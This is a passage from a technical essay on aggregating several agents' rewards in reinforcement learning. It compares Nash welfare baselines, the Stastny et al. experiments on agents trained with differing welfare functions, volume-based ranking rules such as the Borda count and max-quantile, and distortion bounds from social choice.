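Fan and colleagues tested scale invariance in a grid world where an agent collects gold, gems and swords, each of which counts as a separate user's reward. With equal rewards, the Nash learner collected a balanced mix, while a learner that maximized a weighted sum tended to neglect swords. When the researchers raised the value of swords to 50, the weighted-sum learner switched to swords and ignored gems, while the Nash learner kept roughly the same mix. This is good evidence that the invariance still holds when the policy is learned, but the case is favorable because collecting nothing earns nothing, which makes zero a natural baseline, and because increasing a reward makes λ less important.

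Kim and colleagues avoid negative returns by assuming that every reward lies between two positive numbers, L and U. Each return over H steps is then at least HL, whatever the agents do. If U is only 10% larger than L, this fixed offset of HL makes up most of every return, and no policy's welfare can exceed another's by more than 10% under any of the p-means.

Zhong and colleagues require the constant C₀, which they add to every party's reward, to be larger than the absolute value of the rest of the reward. For X, Y and Z, that means more than 10. With C₀ = 11, the products are 231, 238 and 165, so Y wins. With C₀ = 20, X wins, as in the earlier example with that offset. Both values meet the requirement. The paper's guarantees limit how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one for a given C₀, so they don't help in choosing C₀. A designer who wants to preserve the character of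 Nash welfare should keep C₀ as low as possible.

*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) maximizes the sum of the logarithms of expected returns, using a fixed set of recorded behavior and a penalty for straying far from it. Its main tests use simulated robots with objectives such as speed and energy efficiency. They follow the benchmark's usual procedure of rescaling each objective's rewards to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest single-step rewards in the data.

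Dividing by the range doesn't change how Nash welfare ranks policies, because it adds the same constant to every policy's score. Subtracting the lowest reward can change the ranking, because it sets the baseline at the return from getting the worst recorded reward at every step, which may be much lower than any real policy's return. If an objective's rewards usually lie between 0 and 1 but a single recorded step scored −9, the usual rewards rescale to between 0.9 and 1. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top is only an 11% improvement, so the objective has little influence on the choice of policy. One bad step in the data can therefore have the same effect as W.

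FairDICE also shows how Nash welfare sets weights without anyone choosing them. At the best policy, each objective's weight is 1 divided by its return. In the paper's small example, one action gives rewards of (1, 4) and the other (3, 1). Nash welfare is highest when the agent takes the first action 58% of the time, which gives expected returns of 1.83 and 2.75 and weights of 0.55 and 0.36. With these weights fixed, both actions score exactly 2, so every mixture of them has the same weighted sum. Knowing the right weights may therefore not be enough to find the right policy, but the paper proves that it is enough once the penalty for straying from the data is included.

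The method learned from 300 episodes of random movement in a grid of four rooms with three goals, each rewarding a different objective. Maximizing the sum gave a total return of 0.086 and a score of 0.50 on an equality index. Maximizing Nash welfare raised the equality score to a near-perfect 0.996, with a total return of 0.082, about 5% lower. An agent that reaches no goal in this grid gets 0, so 0 is an uncontroversial baseline.

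### Agents trained on different welfare functions

The discussion so far has assumed that one designer chooses a welfare function and a baseline for the whole group. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) studies what happens when owners choose separately and their agents then meet. Its simplest case is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. They get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Maximizing the sum favors Bach, by 5 to 4, while maximizing the lowest return favors Stravinsky, by 2 to 1. Nash welfare favors a coin toss that both players can see, because its expected returns of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either composer.

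The paper treats this game as hard because it is asymmetric. But if we halve the first player's payoffs, Bach gives (2, 1) and Stravinsky gives (1, 2), and the game becomes symmetric. The two composers then have the same sum and the same lowest return, and the coin toss is at least as good as any alternative under all three welfare functions. The players therefore have a reason to disagree only if the original units are comparable. The coin toss maximizes Nash welfare in either set of units.

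The larger experiment used a grid game with two kinds of coin. Both players must step on a cooperation coin together to collect it, and one of them benefits more. Only the player of the matching color can collect a disagreement coin. Always taking cooperation coins maximizes the sum of the players' rewards. Under an inequity-averse welfare function, which subtracts a penalty for gaps between those rewards, the player who benefits less also takes some disagreement coins.

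Each agent learned a cooperative policy that maximized its welfare function and a policy for punishing defectors. Stastny and colleagues then paired agents from separate training runs and scored each pair from 0 to 1. A score of 0 meant a complete failure to cooperate, with the players blocking each other from collecting any coins, and 1 meant the best possible result under at least one of the two welfare functions. Some agents accepted both welfare functions. If one of these agents detected that its partner was following a different function, it picked again at random between the two before considering punishment.

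| One player accepts | Other player: sum only | Other player: inequity-averse only | Other player: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 0.82 | **0.12** | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with the same welfare function cooperated well. Of the two mismatched pairings, one almost completely failed and the other did fine, probably because it matters which player benefits less from cooperation coins. If that player is inequity-averse, it takes disagreement coins, and a partner trained on the sum classifies this as defection and punishes it. Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin game, which have one obvious way to cooperate.

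When one player accepted both welfare functions, the failing pair's score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player it was. But a partner can exploit this flexibility by accepting only the inequity-averse function, which the flexible agent then follows. An owner who prefers that result therefore has a reason to build an agent that accepts no other function.

Two agents that maximize Nash welfare could fail in the same way if they use different baselines. If W is available, an agent that counts failed bargaining as (0, 0) would aim for Y, while one that starts from each agent's worst return would aim for Z. Stastny and colleagues assume that each agent knows the other's reward function, but reward functions don't determine which outcome counts as zero. The owners would have to agree on the baseline in advance or build agents that accept several baselines, which would carry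 the same risk of exploitation.

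## Choosing a policy from the agents' rankings alone

A rule that uses only each agent's ranking of the joint policies doesn't need a baseline for every agent, as Nash welfare does, or common units, as the sum and maximin do. B ranks Z above Y and Y above X whatever scale and offset its designer picks, so multiplying B's rewards by 10 can't change the policy the rule chooses.

The Borda count is a well-known voting rule of this kind. Each agent gives a policy one point for every policy it ranks lower, and the policy with the most points wins. A gives 2 points to X, 1 to Y and 0 to Z, while B gives 0 to X, 1 to Y and 2 to Z, so all three tie. Rankings of only three policies carry little information, but ranking every deterministic policy is impractical. An environment with 243 states and 6 actions, for example, has about 10¹⁸⁹ deterministic policies.

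Alamdari and colleagues define an agent's rank for a policy as the share of all policies, measured by volume instead of by count, that the agent does not prefer to it. They write about one system acting for many people with different reward functions, but the mathematics is the same for agents that share a joint policy.

### Volume as a rank

Suppose that A and B move together between two rooms forever, and at each step they either stay or cross. Staying in the first room earns A 10 and B 0, staying in the second earns A 0 and B 4, and crossing in either direction earns A 6 and B 3. If the return is the average reward per step, then X is the policy of always staying in the first room, Y is crossing at every step, and Z is always staying in the second.

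A policy's state-action occupancy lists the fraction of time, in the long run, that the agents spend taking each action in each state. Here it has four entries: staying in the first room (p), crossing from it (q), staying in the second room (r) and crossing back. In the long run the agents leave each room as often as they enter it, so crossing back also has frequency q, and p + 2q + r = 1. The occupancies that satisfy this equation, with no negative entries, form a triangle with corners X, Y and Z. (The agents approach mixtures of X and Z alone by crossing ever more rarely.) In larger environments the occupancies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, called the state-action occupancy polytope.

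An agent's return is its rewards weighted by these frequencies, so policies that give A the same return lie on a straight line. The line for a return of 6 runs from Y to the point on the opposite edge that mixes 60% X with 40% Z. It leaves 60% of the triangle's area on Z's side, so A likes Y at least as much as 60% of all policies. In general, agent i's share for policy π is

Fᵢ(π) = volume of policies that give i no more than π does / total volume

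B's share for Y is 75%. These shares equal the range-normalized returns only because Y is the middle corner of a triangle. Halfway between Y and Z, A's range-normalized return is 0.3, but A's share is 15%.

A complete ranking of policies determines an agent's returns except for their scale and offset. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives a short proof, using the fact that mixing two policies mixes their returns in the same proportions.

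### Borda count and approval

The volume version of the Borda count maximizes F₁ + … + Fₙ. X and Z each score 1, and Y scores 1.35, which is more than any mixture scores. In larger environments, the best policy can be hard to find because Fᵢ is an S-shaped function of the return. If the winner gives every agent a return on the upper, flattening part of that agent's curve, standard convex optimization can find it approximately. Otherwise, Alamdari and colleagues use an integer program that rounds returns to a grid. They suspect that the exact problem is NP-hard, which would mean that an efficient algorithm probably doesn't exist.

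Under α-approval, an agent approves a policy if its share is at least α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. At α = 50%, both agents approve Y and many other policies, so the rule needs a tie-break. The experiments broke ties by the sum of returns, so units matter again unless someone normalizes the returns first. This tie-break selects 82% Y and 18% X with the original returns, but 91% Y and 9% Z when B's rewards are multiplied by 10.

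If α is at most 1/e, or about 37%, there is always a policy that every agent approves. For α above 7/8, finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard. At α = 1, where agents approve only their favorite policies, even finding a policy with close to the most approvals is hard. The proof builds an environment in which each state represents a conflict between two agents, and no policy can fully satisfy both. Finding the policy with the most approvals then means finding the largest set of agents with no conflicts among them, which is known to be hard.

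### The proportional veto core and quantile fairness

The proportional veto core protects minorities by letting any x% of the agents veto x% of the policies. A coalition of k out of n agents blocks a policy if the policies that all its members prefer to it make up more than 1 − k/n of the volume. The core consists of the policies that no coalition blocks. With two agents, each can block a policy if it prefers more than half of the others, and together they can block any policy that both could improve on. The core then contains Y and mixtures of Y with up to 18% X or up to 9% Z.

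The core is never empty, and a simple procedure finds a policy in it. The agents take turns striking out the policies they like least, each removing slightly less than 1/n of the total volume, so some policies always remain. The result depends on the order of the agents. If A strikes first, B can then remove almost everything except its own favorite among the remaining policies, and the result is close to 91% Y and 9% Z. If B strikes first, the result is close to 82% Y and 18% X. For ordinary votes on a list of candidates, *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) gives an efficient way to compute the core and a way to choose from it that treats all voters alike.

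A policy is q-quantile fair if every agent's share is at least q. Some policy always achieves q = 1/e, however many agents there are. The proof uses the polytope's center of mass, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. The bound can't be improved in general. Suppose that each of three agents loses 1 whenever the group takes a different one of three actions. The group must take some action at least a third of the time, and the agent that loses by it has a share of at most (2/3)² = 4/9. With more agents and actions, this limit falls toward 1/e. (The paper's own example has agents that gain from different actions, which under its definition would allow 5/9.)

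The center of mass doesn't depend on the agents' preferences, so Alamdari and colleagues search for the policy with the highest q. For A and B, this max-quantile rule chooses Y 93% of the time and X 7%, which gives each agent a share of 65%. If the agents' volume curves are known, the search only requires solving a short series of linear programs. Estimating the volumes takes more computation, though efficient randomized methods exist.

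### The warehouse experiments

Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules on the problem of inspecting five warehouses. Each warehouse is normal, risky or in an incident, which gives 3⁵ = 243 states. At each step the system inspects at most one warehouse, and the inspection returns it to normal. Uninspected warehouses deteriorate with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.8. An inspection lowers each agent's reward by 1, and an incident at a warehouse that the agent cares about lowers it by 100 to 250, multiplied by a random scale for that agent. The scales range from 0.25 to the number of agents.

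In one scenario, each of five agents cared about a different warehouse. In the other, each of ten agents cared about a random subset of the warehouses. The table gives the Gini coefficient and Nash welfare, both calculated from range-normalized returns and averaged over ten random instances. A lower Gini coefficient means more equal returns, and Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns.

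| Rule | Gini, 5 agents | Nash, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Nash, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw returns | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Leximin on raw returns | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| 80% approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | **0.536** | 0.103 | **0.680** |
| Max-quantile | **0.019** | **0.536** | **0.063** | 0.647 |

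The sum of returns almost ignored one agent. Max-quantile gave the most equal returns, and with five agents the Borda count came close, although it isn't designed to equalize them. With ten agents, max-quantile had slightly lower Nash welfare than the Borda count, but the gap was not much larger than the standard errors. Approval at α = 1 served one agent perfectly and neglected almost all the others.

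This is good evidence that arbitrary scales can ruin a sum or a maximin rule, but much weaker evidence for using rankings. The researchers drew the scales at random and scored the outcomes after removing them, so rules that used raw returns were bound to do poorly. They left out the obvious competitors, which maximize the sum, the minimum or the product of range-normalized returns. Maximizing the product would by definition score at least as high on Nash welfare as every rule in the table. If the scales had reflected how much each incident mattered to an agent, serving some agents better than others might have been right.

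The tests were also small. Each rule ran in less than ten minutes, but sampling 500,000 random policies to estimate the volumes took up to two hours per instance on 20 parallel processes. Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of agents, states and actions will require better algorithms.

### Slight and strong preferences

Suppose three robots each earn 1 per apple and can follow policy P, which gives them 10, 10 and 0 apples, or policy Q, which gives them 9, 9 and 10. P yields 20 apples in total and Q yields 28. The first two robots each prefer P by one apple, while the third prefers Q by ten. With only these two policies and their mixtures, each robot's share runs from 0 at its worse policy to 1 at its better one, so P has a Borda score of 2 and Q has 1. Choosing the policy with the higher Borda score gives the group eight fewer apples than Q would, because two slight preferences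 outweigh a strong one. Max-quantile chooses between P and Q by a coin toss, which yields 24 apples on average.

Range normalization makes the same mistake here, for a similar reason. A share is also a score between 0 and 1, and adding shares treats ten percentage points for A as equal to ten for B. The Borda count adds the agents' shares, and max-quantile maximizes the lowest one. Both therefore compare agents, using a convention that depends on which other policies exist. This dependence violates the independence condition in Arrow's theorem, so the theorem doesn't rule these methods out.

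The defense of range normalization also applies here: without a common unit, nobody can call one agent's preference slight and another's strong. But shares also distort how strongly a single agent prefers one policy to another, which can be measured without comparing agents. A's return is 6 higher under Y than under Z, and 4 higher under X than under Y. A's shares rise in the same proportion in the two-room example, but a trivial change to the environment is enough to alter that proportion.

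### Whether volume is a neutral measure

Suppose the second room has two buttons for staying instead of one, and both do the same thing. The possible returns are the same as before, but the polytope is now a tetrahedron with Z at two of its corners. More of its volume lies near Z, which A likes least and B likes most. A's share for Y rises from 60% to 1 − (4/10)² = 84%, and B's falls from 75% to (3/4)² = 56%. Y now appears to serve A well and B poorly, so max-quantile moves toward Z.

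Irrelevant details also change the shares, just as they change the weights under variance normalization. In the last row of the table, there is only one button, but the second room's light turns red or blue randomly at every step.

| Description of the environment | A's share for Y | B's share for Y | Max-quantile choice | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 75% | 93% Y, 7% X | (6.27, 2.80) |
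| Two buttons for staying in the second room | 84% | 56% | 81% Y, 19% Z | (4.87, 3.19) |
| Random light in the second room | 73% | 68% | 97% Y, 3% Z | (5.82, 3.03) |

B's owner would therefore gain by adding a useless button, and with enough such buttons the choice would approach Z. The Borda count is less sensitive here and still picks Y with one extra button. The method of drawing random policies also matters. Drawing points uniformly from the original triangle gives Y an average weight of a third, while drawing the probability of crossing from each room uniformly gives it 41%.

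Merging identical actions removes exact duplicates but not near-duplicates. Variance normalization has the same problem. Measuring the set of feasible returns instead of the set of occupancies might work better. A duplicate adds no new pair of returns, so A's share for Y would stay at 60% and B's at 75% in every row.

That would not remove the influence of W, the policy with returns of (−20, 3). In an ordinary Borda count over the four policies, with half a point for ties, X, Y, Z and W score 3, 3.5, 4 and 1.5, so Z wins. If W is instead another way of staying in one of the rooms, the volume version's choice changes from Y to a mixture of 73% Y and 27% Z. Unlike ordinary rankings, volumes depend on how bad W is, because agents also rank mixtures that contain a little of W. If W gave A −200, the mixture would be about two-thirds Z.

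### The cost of seeing only rankings

Computer scientists use distortion to measure how much welfare can be lost by choosing from rankings alone. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues define it in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) as the highest total utility of any option divided by the total utility of the chosen one, in the worst case over all utilities that fit the rankings. Suppose half the agents prefer a to b, the other half prefer b to a, and the rule picks a. The agents who prefer a may be almost indifferent, with utilities of about 1/2 for both options, while those who prefer b get 0 from a and 1 from b. The total utility of b is then about three times that of a.

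For the ordinary Borda count, the loss has no upper limit. For example, if the three-way tie between X, Y and Z goes to Y, the chosen policy could be almost worthless to both agents, because the rankings are consistent with A getting nearly all its utility from X and B getting nearly all of its from Z.

Other rules do better, especially if they choose at random with well-designed probabilities. In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) calculated the worst cases for rules that give points by position in the ranking. With three options, the lowest distortion such a rule can achieve is about 5.5 if it always picks the highest-scoring option, and 1.87 if it picks options with probabilities proportional to their scores. No rule of any kind can get below about 1.83. With five options, the figures for the two scoring methods are 11.4 and 2.47. For m options,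 the best possible distortion grows as m² without randomization and as √m with it.

A bound that grows with the number of options is useless when there are 10¹⁸⁹ policies. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) studies utilities that are weighted sums of an option's features, as returns are weighted sums of occupancies. Its bounds depend on the number of features, d, so adding duplicate options doesn't weaken them, although duplicating an action would, because it raises d. The best randomized rule has a distortion of order √d. In the warehouses, d would be 243 × 6 = 1,458, and the proven bound of 2√d would be about 76, which is too weak to be reassuring. The worst cases may be rare, though. In tests on film ratings and an opinion survey, the worst-case loss fell as d grew.

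Noisy choices reduce distortion because they reveal something about strength of preference. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone makes random errors with the same β as in the Bradley–Terry model. With many voters, the Borda count's distortion is then at most

β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

however many options there are. At β = 5 this is about 5.1. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee less than half this value. But a β that is the same for everyone is itself a common unit, with all the problems of treating choice noise as one.

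The bounds without noise assume that each agent's utilities are normalized, typically so that they add up to 1 or run from 0 to 1. Ge and colleagues point out that without any such assumption, no deterministic rule has a finite distortion, and with many voters the best randomized rule ignores the rankings and picks an option at random. Aziz calls the wish for reasonable bounds a somewhat "self-serving" reason to normalize. Because of the normalization, distortion measures the loss against a normalized sum, and doesn't measure the loss if one agent really has a thousand times as much at stake. Nash welfare is an exception, since it needs no common scale. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) shows that a randomized rule can guarantee a Nash welfare within a factor of order log m of the best, provided utilities are never negative.

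Most of these losses come from ranking a short list without mixtures, as people do when they vote. They don't apply to Alamdari and colleagues' method in the same way, because a ranking of the whole polytope determines every range-normalized return exactly. A designer with such rankings could maximize the normalized sum without distortion. Using volumes instead lowers the normalized sum only slightly in the two-room example, where max-quantile achieves 98% of the highest possible sum in the original environment and 95% after the useless button is added.
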